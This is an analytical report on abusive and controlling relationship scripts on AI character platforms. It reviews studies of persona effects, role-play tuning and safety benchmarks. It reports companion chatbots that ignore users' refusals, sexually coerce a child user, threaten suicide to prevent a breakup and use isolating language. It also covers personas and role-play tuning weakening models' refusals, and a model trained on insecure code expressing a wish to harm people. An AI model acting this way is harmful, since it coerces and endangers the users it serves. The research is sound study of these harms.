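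**The bully** is usually a classmate whose power is social. In one greeting with 35 million interactions, a teacher assigns the user a project with one of the school's top bullies, who tells her she looks weak. She has to put up with him long enough to discover another side to him, as in the enemies-to-lovers stories common in fan fiction.

This script leaves the user the most freedom of the four. She doesn't live with the bully or owe him money, and she can answer back without breaking the premise. One of the most popular bullies is a girl, "Alice the Bully", who had 259 million interactions in the data that Lee and Joseph collected, the fourth-highest total. In her greeting, she bumps into the user on purpose and says, "Get out of my way, you dweeb." The greeting doesn't set up a romance, and a user could make friends with her, humiliate her or report her to the head teacher.

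### Scripts outside romance

Controlling characters aren't always romantic partners. *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by the network analysis company Graphika, describes characters that people in online eating-disorder communities make for one another. Some are "buddies" who claim to be starving themselves too and praise the user for doing it. Others are anorexia "coaches" who insult the user to enforce discipline. Graphika also found a "toxic boyfriend" who discourages the user from eating as part of the romance.

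The coach holds power much as an abusive partner does, by degrading the user and making approval conditional. But the coach's demands concern the user's own body, and she can meet them only away from the screen, whereas in a mafia romance she can obey by typing that her character obeys. The fictional frame therefore protects her much less, even though the persona definition may contain no violence or explicit content.

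These characters have small audiences by the platform's standards. Two of the coaches on Character.AI had about 3,000 and 5,000 chats. But the evidence about them is more direct, because Graphika's analysts chatted with several of them. One coach began its chat with an analyst by saying it had thought the analyst was useless.

Some scripts outside romance are about care. Lee and Joseph found greetings in which a partner comforts an autistic user during a meltdown, and others in which someone catches the user self-harming and consoles them. The researchers call the self-harm cluster possibly alarming, but they also see people seeking support they may not be able to find elsewhere. They note that the user in these stories seldom asks for help, and that someone instead discovers the secret and makes them accept help.

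### Sexualised characters who appear to be minors

Graphika also searched five platforms for characters that present minors sexually. As of 31 January 2025, its analysts had identified more than 10,000. Nearly all were on Chub AI, the repository for character cards, where they counted 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage. On the other four platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI), they found more than 100. The analysts didn't talk to any of these characters. When they searched for violent extremists, they found no more than 50 characters on any platform.

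These counts come from keyword searches, so they aren't comparable with the percentages from Character.AI. The searches show that thousands of such characters exist and that some platforms have far more than others. They would miss characters whose creators avoided the obvious words.

Teenagers may want characters of their own age, so a teenage character is not necessarily a sexualised one. Kieserman and colleagues report that 21% of popular characters with a stated age include someone aged 13 to 17. Only 23% have a stated age, so this is about 5% of all popular characters. They write in their discussion that an "overwhelming majority" of characters are explicitly underage, but their figures contradict this. They labelled intimacy between a minor and an adult as taboo but don't say how often they found it.

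### Chatbot-simulated violence

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, proposes the term "chatbot-simulated" violence for interactive role-play in which the chatbot helps to produce an abusive, gendered script. Its main examples are rape, incest and child sexual abuse. McGlynn and colleagues avoid "roleplay" in the name because they think "play" makes the conduct sound harmless.

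The report has three other categories. In chatbot-driven violence, the chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting, for example by sexually harassing the user. In chatbot-enabled violence, it helps someone stalk or harass another person. In chatbot-normalising violence, it trivialises or endorses abuse, for example by agreeing with a misogynistic remark. The categories can overlap.

The idea of simulated violence draws attention to the model's contribution. A novel about rape doesn't write new scenes on request, and a chatbot does. The report also documents how little effort the request can take. In February 2026, the character-creation menu on Chub AI suggested "rape", "incest" and "underage" among its tags. (The executive summary attributes these tags to Character.AI, but the body of the report and a screenshot attribute them to Chub AI.)

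The category fits the four romance scripts less well. McGlynn and colleagues worry that users may become desensitised and may "rehearse abuse against women and girls", which assumes the user plays the abuser. In the scripts that the two content studies describe, the user is usually the target. If those scripts do harm, they are more likely to teach users to tolerate control than to exert it. A possessive boyfriend character is also hard to classify. The report lists coercive and controlling behaviour under chatbot-driven violence, and the character may start questioning the user unprompted, but he does so because a creator wrote him that way. The definitions cover the chatbot and the user, with no clear place for the creator.

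Calling a simulation "violence" also assumes that a fictional scene injures someone, which needs evidence. The report argues that immersive and personalised role-play may blur the line between fantasy and everyday life, but it doesn't measure this. Its review of more than 2,300 studies found only 16 that dealt with violence against women and girls by or through chatbots, and six of these were about Replika. The report considers it highly likely that non-consensual scenarios are common, but says more research is needed on how common they are.

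### The comparison with romance fiction

None of the four romance scripts is new. Kieserman and colleagues link the power imbalances to tropes in popular romance, citing a 2021 article by Megan Maas and Amy Bonomi on abuse in the "virgin-beast" trope. The researchers also note that mafia heroes have become more common in the genre, and suggest that the kidnapping plots come from romantic fantasy novels such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which retell old stories about a woman who falls in love with her captor.

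This history is a good reason not to treat an abusive character as evidence that its creator is abusive or damaged. Readers have long enjoyed dangerous men in books without wanting to meet one, and a creator who writes "cold mafia husband" may be naming a genre. The history also makes the popularity figures less surprising, because if millions of people buy these stories, some of them will want to role-play one.

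The comparison is weaker as a defence of the characters because it assumes that the novels are harmless. Maas and Bonomi's article is about identifying abuse in romantic fiction. Lee and Joseph say that the tropes closely resemble existing romance and that critics have accused the genre of reinforcing gender roles. They add that some feminist scholars see it as a way to challenge men's power over women. They also cite work on arranged-marriage fan fiction, whose premise resembles some of the greetings in their data. They conclude that the resemblance "does not excuse any possible consequences of the site".

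Character platforms also differ from novels in who controls the plot. A novelist can make a cruel hero repent later in the book, and readers of conventional romance can count on a happy ending. On a character platform, the creator can write in a man's description that he hates the user but will fall in love with her. He might, but nobody has written the scene in which he changes.

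## How a character's traits change what the model says

The model has to write every scene that a creator leaves out. Rob's creator wrote about his jealousy of Sam but not about money, so if Jess mentions a pay rise, the model has to write Rob's reply without guidance on that subject. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how it can do this. A model that learns to predict human writing does better if it can work out what kind of person is speaking. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of his ambition.

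*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In human writing, certain traits, values and styles tend to appear together. Men whom a writer calls jealous presumably check phones, sulk and demand explanations more often than other men do. The word "jealous" in Rob's definition therefore makes the model more likely to produce all of this behaviour, and can bring in a good part of a relational script, including behaviour that his creator never considered.

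Traits can also affect answers unrelated to the story. A careless character asked for medical advice will most likely give careless advice. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control such traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers four traits, reports that these patterns were present after 0.22% of one model's initial training. Later training to make the model a safe assistant changed how it expressed the traits but didn't erase the patterns.

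### The assistant as one character among many

The polite assistant that most people know from ChatGPT is also a persona, which developers train into the model after it has learned to predict text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles. The activity differed most along a scale from consultants and reviewers at one end to bards and ghosts at the other, and the default assistant was very close to the consultants' end.

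The researchers then altered the internal activity directly. Pushing it away from the assistant's end made the models more willing to fully adopt another identity, while pushing it toward that end made them more resistant to harmful requests that relied on a persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. Flippant, mercurial and bitter were among the traits far from the assistant's end, and they would fit many of the husband characters on Character.AI.

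A model playing a character may refuse harmful requests less often if refusing is partly a habit of the assistant it normally plays. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with a persona initially complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. The persona therefore seems to have made their refusals less accurate.

### What role-play tuning rewards

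*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small general-purpose Qwen model that was given a detailed character profile. Its replies were fluent and suited the scene but used little of the profile. Its training had not specifically rewarded using those details. After role-play tuning (further training to stay in character), the model used many more of them, such as the character's scar and amber eyes.

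*MOA* (2025) describes one such reward in full. A second model scores each reply on how competently it converses, how consistent it is with the persona and how well it matches the persona's style of speech. None of the three scores measures whether the reply could hurt anyone. If Rob's definition has him bring Sam up again, a reply that drops the subject for good would probably lose points for consistency.

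Platforms have a commercial reason to tune their models this way. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models less convincing as villains, and users soon lose interest in a mafia husband character who keeps recommending couples counselling. According to Wei and colleagues, platforms often also tune their models for less restricted dialogue.

Training a model to play a character can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even outside the role. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each to play one character, and tested whether they would refuse plainly harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of them, and the 95 versions refused 74.8% on average. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5%. The one trained as Gaston, the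 bully in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the one trained as Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

Some of the average fall may have little to do with role-play. Earlier research cited by Zhao and colleagues found that further training on entirely harmless material can also weaken refusals. This effect doesn't easily explain the gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine, since both versions went through the same procedure with different characters' lines.

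Marks and colleagues offer an explanation based on a related experiment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated chats. In their account, a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made the model more likely to take on a malicious character. The wider effect went away when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

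By that reasoning, teaching a model to act as Gaston should be fairly harmless as long as the training makes clear that it is acting. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary role-play tuning doesn't make this clear enough, though they didn't test that explanation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

Models can also learn to role-play better while keeping more of their refusals. In a smaller test with ten characters, ordinary tuning cut the refusal rate from above 98% to 76.4% for Llama, 88.2% for a Qwen model and 93.1% for Google's Gemma. Zhao and colleagues then tried a method that picks out the training examples most likely to weaken safety and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those. With this method, Llama's refusal rate was 92.5%, and its role-play score was about the same as with ordinary tuning.

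Their experiment changed the model itself for each character. On a character platform, one model usually plays thousands of characters, and only the persona definition changes. Researchers need to keep the model fixed to learn what a definition does.

### Experiments that change only the persona

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 25 personality descriptions of about 50 words each. They placed one description at a time in the model's instructions and asked roughly 380 questions on eight subjects, including medicine, finance, hacking and emotional manipulation. An automated judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the descriptions.

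| Personality | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Kind | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Organised and kind | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Unkind | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Careless | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Narcissistic | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathic | 27.6 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 48.3 |

The careless description told the model that it was "careless, disorganized, inefficient, negligent, impulsive, sloppy". None of these words mentions cruelty or crime, yet Llama's unsafe answers rose from 3.3% with the neutral description to 41.4% with the careless one. The kind description is a fairer comparison because it has the same structure as the careless one. Both tell the model that it is a person, while the neutral description calls it a helpful AI assistant. On all four models, the careless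 description produced more than three times as many unsafe answers as the kind one.

The effect appeared across several subjects. Averaged over all the descriptions, Llama gave unsafe answers to about 25% of the questions on misinformation and hacking, 18.5% of those on medicine and 15% of those on manipulation, which included gaslighting. Questions on bias had the lowest rate, at 7%. Two larger models that reason at length before answering did no better than Llama. With personality descriptions in their instructions, they gave unsafe answers 21.5% and 23.3% of the time.

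Creators can't predict a character's behaviour by adding up the effects of its individual traits. On Llama, a character who was both careless and unkind gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, less than half the rate for one who was only careless. On Gemma, a character who was organised, kind and calm gave unsafe answers 47.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for one who was only organised and kind and 14.5% for one who was only calm. The exact wording may matter as much as the traits.

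Example dialogue can also outweigh the description. When Li and colleagues added five harmless exchanges that showed the personality in everyday situations, the average across descriptions fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. The two Qwen models improved much less. Character cards have a field for example dialogue, but a creator who fills it with scenes of Rob questioning Jess is unlikely to get the same benefit.

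Other experiments confirm that the size of the effect depends on the model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), several models wrote posts and comments as 43 personas. A classifier identified the correct persona for 32.6% of the texts, compared with 2.3% for guessing, and personas were much easier to recognise in text from some models than from others. In *PersonaHate* (2026), all three commercial models tested refused fewer requests for hateful text when given personas, but the drop was far larger in one than in the other two.

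The kind of persona matters too. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and counted how often they refused harmless requests. The personas affected refusals less in more capable models, and the choice of model and task had a large effect. The researchers think earlier work overestimated persona effects. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, though, because a character's religion implies much less about how he answers a question than his carelessness does.

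All of these findings come from laboratory studies in which researchers wrote the personas and used extreme versions of each trait. On live platforms, creators write the characters, and companies choose the models and add their own instructions.

### The benchmark of sixteen platforms

Wei and colleagues tested 3,200 characters on sixteen platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. From each platform, they took 100 of the most popular characters and 100 others chosen at random from the default listing. They used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, an existing safety test with sixteen categories such as fraud, defamation and dangerous information. Each character answered 50 questions, so each group of 100 covered all 5,000 once.

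The researchers asked each question twice in a row in a new chat, because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user says. They joined the two answers and had MD-Judge, an automated judge, rate the result from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. MD-Judge matched the researchers' labels on 85.2% of the 500 answers they had labelled by hand.

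The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.7%. Joyland had the highest rate of the platforms, at about 80%. LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%, which was still higher than the rate for any general-purpose model. Those models are now old, so the comparison describes 2025.

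The researchers chose the questions that SALAD-Bench calls "attack enhanced" because they are harder to handle safely, so the 65.1% doesn't measure how often ordinary messages get a harmful reply. Asking twice may also have raised the figure, since it gave each character a second chance to produce something unsafe.

The general models answered without a character, but they also differed from the platforms in underlying model, tuning and company instructions, so the gap between 65.1% and 17.7% can't be attributed to personas alone. To isolate the effect of the characters, Wei and colleagues compared each one with others on the same platform.

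### How to read one character's score

A character's unsafety score is the share of its assigned questions that it answered unsafely. The normalised score subtracts the score of the platform:

normalised score = character's unsafety score − platform's unsafety score

Suppose a character gives 40 unsafe answers out of 50 on a platform with an average unsafety score of 0.65. The character's unsafety score is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, and its normalised score is 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15. A character that matched the platform's average would have a normalised score of 0.

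Fifty questions are too few to say much about one character. If a character's true rate is 0.65, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

About one character in twenty, or roughly 160 in a sample of 3,200, would be at least 0.13 away from its true rate by luck alone, so the +0.15 in the example is suggestive at best. Group averages are much steadier. The researchers left out groups with less than 1% of the sample, or 32 characters, and for a group of that size the error from the choice of questions falls to about 0.01.

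Something about the individual characters changes the answers, beyond the differences that chance produces. Wei and colleagues split the answers of general models into 100 sets of 50, as if 100 identical characters had given them, and the scores varied about as much as chance predicts. For the real characters, chance alone couldn't explain the distribution of scores on any of the sixteen platforms.

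### Traits, relationships and popularity

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's personality, occupation, relationship to the user and other features. The table's last column converts the average scores into unsafe answers out of 50 on a platform with a score of 0.65. An average character on that platform would give 32.5 unsafe answers.

| Group of characters | Average normalised score | Unsafe answers out of 50 |
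|---|---|---|
| Villains and members of criminal groups | above +0.15 | more than 40 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +0.13 | 39 |
| Enemy of the user | +0.082 | 36.6 |
| Paramour of the user | +0.072 | 36.1 |
| Dislikes the user | +0.05 | 35 |
| Likes the user | −0.019 | 31.6 |
| Friend of the user | −0.042 | 30.4 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −0.10 | 27.5 |

These results are unsurprising, except that paramours scored nearly as badly as enemies. Manipulative, vindictive and reckless characters were also among the ten worst personality groups. The result for reckless characters fits the laboratory result for carelessness, which makes it more likely that both are real.

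Personality was related to the score in all sixteen question categories except privacy. A character's race made almost no difference. Male and female characters also had similar scores, so gender alone doesn't explain why the typical harsh boyfriend character scores badly.

The number of unsafe answers varied more between platforms than between character traits. A cruel character gave about 11 or 12 more unsafe answers out of 50 than a humble one, while the gap between Joyland and LoveScape was about 20.

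Popular characters scored worse than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was at most about 0.1, and it was statistically significant on 8 of those 13, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. Wei and colleagues suggest that stricter safety measures might make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms little incentive to introduce such measures. The result fits Kieserman and colleagues' finding that popular characters on Character.AI more often have violent or controlling scripts. Longer definitions could again be part of the reason, since they would give the model more material for staying in character.

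### Whether the definition causes the behaviour

The benchmark shows that characters with certain traits tend to give more unsafe answers, but not that the traits cause them, because traits often occur together. A villain is often also cruel, hostile to the user and designed for adult content, and adult characters had higher scores than the rest on all nine platforms where the researchers could compare them. Wei and colleagues examined the traits one at a time, so their averages can't separate the effect of cruelty from the effects of the traits that usually accompany it. They also trained a classifier to identify riskier characters from these features, but a feature can help predict risk without causing it.

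The labels are also based on incomplete information. Gemini was given each character's name, tags, description and opening scenario but not its full definition, which most platforms hide. If a creator describes a character as cruel in the public description and also writes twenty hidden rules about how he treats the user, the hidden rules may affect what the model says more than the description does.

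Subtracting the platform's average removes only part of the difference between platforms. Joyland's average is about 0.80, so no character there can score more than about 0.20 above it, while a LoveScape character could score about 0.61 above that platform's average. The effect of cruelty might look weaker on Joyland just because its characters have less room to get worse. Platforms may also respond differently to the same definition, as the four models did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

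The bigger difficulty in applying these results to abusive relationship scripts is that most of the questions concerned matters such as fraud, hacking and false information. Even the category for persuasion and manipulation tests whether a character will help someone manipulate other people, not whether it will manipulate the user. A character written as a possessive husband could refuse to explain a scam and then demand to see the user's phone. He may also count as a character who likes the user, and those characters scored slightly better than average.

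A character's rudeness may also have affected the judge's ratings. Toxic language counts as unsafe, so a cruel character who refuses to help with a crime but insults the user could still be rated unsafe. In answers to questions on other subjects, toxic language was more than twice as common on the platforms as in the general models (7.7% against 3.2%). It is arguably more relevant to the study of abusive scripts than advice on breaking the law, but the overall score combines the two.

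Each question also started a new chat, so the scores can't show whether a character gets worse over a long conversation. Multi-turn tests address that, but *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used neutral characters on Character.AI because openly toxic ones might have inflated the rate of harm.

Together, the benchmark and the laboratory experiments still make it likely that definitions cause some of the difference. Li and colleagues changed only a short description, and the answers changed a great deal. One trait probably has a smaller effect on a live platform than the jump from 3.3% to 41.4%, because every character there already differs from the default assistant and the typical one already gives unsafe answers to most of the test questions.

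A fairly simple, direct test would be to make two private copies of Rob on the same platform, with the same name, greeting and model, and change only "jealous" to "easy-going" in one copy's definition. Researchers would send both copies identical messages, including some that might provoke a jealous man, such as "I'm seeing Sam on Friday". People who didn't know which copy had written each reply would then judge whether it was controlling. If the jealous copy was more controlling, and swapping the two words between the copies made the other copy more controlling, the definition would be the cause.

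The test would need more than 50 messages. Each copy would have to answer about 185 messages for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.65 to 0.78, the gap for cruel characters. Detecting a rise of 0.05, the gap for characters who dislike the user, would take nearly 1,400 messages per copy. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with other characters and on other platforms, in case the result depended on a quirk of Rob's text or of one model. The test with 90 copies has already shown that outsiders can run this kind of experiment on Character.AI.

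## How abusive dynamics develop during a conversation

Rob's creator, Jess and the model all shape what happens between Rob and Jess. The creator wrote Rob's persona definition before the chat began, and Jess and the model then take turns adding messages. Tests that ask a character a single question in a new chat can't show how these contributions combine, because a controlling relationship takes several turns to form.

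### The greeting and the first reply

The creator starts the conversation by writing the character's greeting. In Rob's greeting, he asks who drove Jess home, so she begins the chat after a late night, with a suspicious boyfriend to answer. Some creators specify much more of the user's part. Kieserman and colleagues quote one who tells the user that she is an energetic nerd, always first to answer in class. Others leave it open. The creator of a character with 38.6 million interactions wrote, "make up the situation, roleplay however you want".

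Jess then decides how to play her part. If she writes that it was only Sam and that she's sorry, she accepts that she owes Rob an explanation and adds Sam and an apology to the scene. If she laughs and asks what's for dinner, she keeps Rob as her boyfriend but drops the interrogation. She could also change the relationship by announcing that she's his landlady. The easiest reply is usually the one that fits the scene, since the greeting contains a question and most people answer questions.

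The model generates Rob's reply from Jess's words as well as the creator's. An apology from Jess makes a second accusation more likely, while a joke about dinner makes it less likely, even though the instruction about Sam is still in the prompt.

### How far the model follows the user's tone

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar services had posted on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. When a user's message showed more of an emotion, the chatbot's next message tended to show more of it too. A rise of 0.3 in the user's joy score went with a rise of about 0.1 in the chatbot's, while the same rise in anger went with a rise of only about 0.03.

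The chatbots also expressed less anger and disgust overall than the users did, and more joy and optimism. An angry user therefore tended to get a reply that was angrier than the chatbot's usual replies but not angry by the user's standards. Chu and colleagues describe the chatbots as amplifying emotions, but their test compared each reply with the chatbot's own average. It shows that the chatbots reacted to sudden bursts of emotion, but it doesn't show that they expressed more emotion than the users had.

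Moderation software gave 26.8% of the conversations a score above 0.5 for sexual content, violence, harassment or self-harm. When a user wrote such content, the chatbot played along in roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent cases and about 45% of the harassment cases. It seldom refused or changed the subject. The percentages for the chatbot's replies are rough because GPT-4.1 classified them and matched human annotators only 61% of the time.

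The researchers conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful talk. The table shows their counts of when each side first wrote something above the threshold. The last two columns give the totals for the first four turns.

| Content | Users, first turn | Chatbots, first turn | Users, first four turns | Chatbots, first four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
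| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |

On the first turn, users have higher figures than the chatbots in every row. Over four turns, users are clearly higher only for self-harm, and the chatbots are much higher for violence and harassment. This looks more like users and chatbots encouraging each other than like users pushing a passive chatbot into abuse.

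Even the first-turn figures are hard to interpret, because a screenshot can begin in the middle of a chat. The median conversation had five turns, which may be the most startling part of a longer role-play. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people post extreme exchanges more often than dull ones. Humour was the largest theme in the comments under harmful replies, so many users may have been provoking the chatbot for laughs. The models are also several years old.

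### When refusal becomes part of the plot

Suppose Rob, the character played by the model, has asked about Sam three times, and Jess, the user, types, "Stop asking me about him." She may be writing a line for the girlfriend in the story, in which case a good scene might have Rob ask again. Or she may have had enough of the scene. The model has to continue from the same message in either case.

In fiction, a refusal often raises the tension before the other character presses on. A Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues guessed that the models were trained on "dubcon" fan fiction, in which consent is dubious. Character.AI hasn't confirmed this, but a model could also learn from other kinds of fiction that characters persist after being refused. Jess can try stepping out of character by writing the model a note in brackets, but this may not work.

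Users often complain that chatbots ignore refusals. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika users' reports, found that 177 users, or 22.1%, complained of persistent sexual behaviour, including after a plain "no" or "stop". *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases an exchange in which Replika narrates grabbing the user by the hair and kissing them. The user types "STOP", Replika asks whether it should stop, and the user has to say so again. Replika has no outside creator who might have written an aggressive character, so the behaviour must have come from the company's model and settings, the earlier conversation or both.

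Some users edit the character's messages to stop unwanted advances. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, includes a post about bots that kept forcing closeness and restraining the user's character until the user edited the bots' messages. Editing probably works better than objecting because it removes the advance from the prompt, so the model has less of that scene to continue. If the user objects instead, the prompt contains an advance followed by a refusal, which also fits a scene of pursuit.

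The Washington Post's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* describes an 11-year-old girl, identified as R, who began chatting on Character.AI in June 2024, although its terms required users to be at least 13. Her mother later found dozens of conversations on her phone. One, with a character called "Mafia Husband", had turned sexual. When R wrote that she didn't want this, the character answered, "I don't care what you want", and told her she had no choice. Her mother thought the messages came from a human predator and went to the police.

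R had opened her chats with messages like "What's up? I'm bored." The creator chose the name "Mafia Husband" and any premise behind it, and the model wrote the threat. The article doesn't reproduce the persona definition, so it's unclear whether the creator had asked for a man who overrides refusals. The bride's refusal is a stock line in forced-marriage stories, and the software responded to R, a child, as though her refusal were that line.

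According to The Washington Post, another character besides "Mafia Husband", a "School Bully", described several boys assaulting R, and in some chats the app displayed a notice that a reply hadn't met its guidelines. The company declined to comment on a possible lawsuit. Its head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, pointed to the later ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which he called "an extraordinary step for our company".

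### How one hostile line becomes a pattern

A hostile reply doesn't have to be likely to turn up eventually. Suppose that a mild character has a 2% chance of producing one each time it answers. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 replies would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. The 2% is invented, and replies in a real chat aren't independent, because each one influences the next.

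After the character's first hostile line, the conversation depends a good deal on how the user responds. If the user apologises, the chat contains an accusation that led to an apology. After five such exchanges, a sixth is the obvious continuation, even if the character's creator never asked for one. If the user ignores the line or regenerates the reply, the model has less of a pattern to continue. The creator still influences the conversation through the persona definition, which the software keeps sending to the model while older messages drop out.

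This part of the mechanism has the least direct evidence. Five-turn screenshots are too short to show a slow escalation, and few people give researchers longer records. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also answered diary prompts with excerpts from their chats.

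The companions coaxed participants to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some made coercive statements, pressed unwanted sexual scenes on users or baited them into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship, a tactic abusive partners also use to stop someone from leaving.

Chen and Hiniker attribute the pattern to design, arguing that companies profit when users stay. Companies do have that incentive, but interviews and excerpts can't show what they intended. A model trained on thousands of break-up scenes could produce a suicide threat without any instruction to keep customers. A sample of sixteen volunteers also can't show how common such behaviour is.

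### A vocabulary for the behaviours

"Toxic" and "abusive" cover everything from sulking to simulated rape, so researchers need narrower terms. Zhang and colleagues built a taxonomy from 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had shared on Replika's main Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. They identified 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. The table shows the seven closest to coercive control. Its last column isn't part of their taxonomy.

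| Behaviour | Share of harmful cases | What it covers | Closest element of coercive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Unwanted sexual remarks or advances, and sexual talk involving minors | Sexual coercion |
| Disregard | 13.2% | Dismissing the user's feelings or needs | Belittling, if it continues |
| Physical aggression | 8.0% | Acting out, encouraging or trivialising physical harm | Assaults and threats |
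| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | Yelling, insults and scolding | Humiliation |
| Control | 6.2% | Coercion or open claims to dominance | Regulating everyday life |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or implying it | Monitoring |
| Manipulation | 3.5% | Gaslighting, guilt, deception or pressure to buy things | Undermining a partner's judgement |

The other six are antisocial behaviour, infidelity, misinformation, biased opinions, encouragement of substance abuse, and encouragement of self-harm. Misinformation was the most common of all 13, at 18.7%. In one example, Replika described the French Open as a golf tournament.

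These percentages are shares of the cases judged harmful, not of all Replika conversations. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 entries by hand and judged 454 (22.7%) harmful. GPT-4o then coded the remaining 33,390, and the final share judged harmful was 29.3%, so GPT-4o probably labelled entries harmful more often than the researchers would have. The data also include only what users chose to share.

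Some of the labels cover very mild behaviour. In the example for control, a user asks whether to leave work early and is told that they should, "because you want to spend more time with me". A jealous partner could say that as part of a long pattern of control, but a partner in a happy relationship could say it too. Coercive control is by definition sustained, so a single excerpt can't establish it.

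The taxonomy also has no separate entry for isolation or for control over money. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) includes both among five signs of a controlling boyfriend that it spreads over a conversation: isolation, belittling, fear, control over money and monitoring. Each sign has three levels of severity. The mild form of monitoring is "he texts a lot when i'm out, just likes knowing i'm okay", and in the severe form he goes through her phone.

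A scale like this would suit role-play too. Rob's question about who drove Jess home is near the mild end. A researcher with the full chat could record which signs appear, how strong they are and whether they return after Jess objects.

Zhang and colleagues also classify the AI's part in the harm by who starts it and how directly the AI takes part:

- A **perpetrator** starts the behaviour and carries it out, as when Rob insults Jess without provocation.
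- An **instigator** starts it and encourages the user to act. Rob would be one if he suggested that Jess stop seeing Sam.
- A **facilitator** joins in something the user started. If Jess writes that Rob smashes her phone and the model narrates the pieces hitting the floor, it is facilitating.
- An **enabler** approves of what the user started, or lets it pass. Jess might say that only jealous men really love you, and Rob might agree.

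One chat can go through all four roles in ten minutes. The scheme suits Replika, where the only parties are the user and the company's AI. On a character platform, if Rob brought up Sam because his creator told him to, the scheme would still count Rob as a perpetrator and would leave out the creator's role.

### A test with simulated users

For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Prerna Juneja and Lika Lomidze had Gemini 2.5 Flash play the user, so they did not have to rely on screenshots that users chose to share. The model wrote messages for nine simulated people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the online "incel" community. Each simulated person first got to know a romantic partner on Replika, then went through scenarios such as planning to skip meals or admitting to nightly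 drinking. There were 25 scenarios, each lasting up to 15 turns.

GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, and its safety labels matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250. The small talk at the start of the conversations lowered the overall rate. When a simulated user announced a risky plan, 65.8% of the replies were harmful. Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies and set a boundary in 1.4%.

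Most of the harm therefore came from Replika agreeing with the user. It told one depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The reply was meant to sound kind, but an abusive partner might use the same words to isolate someone. It came from the withdrawal scenario, in which 46.9% of replies were harmful. When the user brought a knife into a sexual role-play, 48.6% of replies were harmful, mostly because Replika continued the scene.

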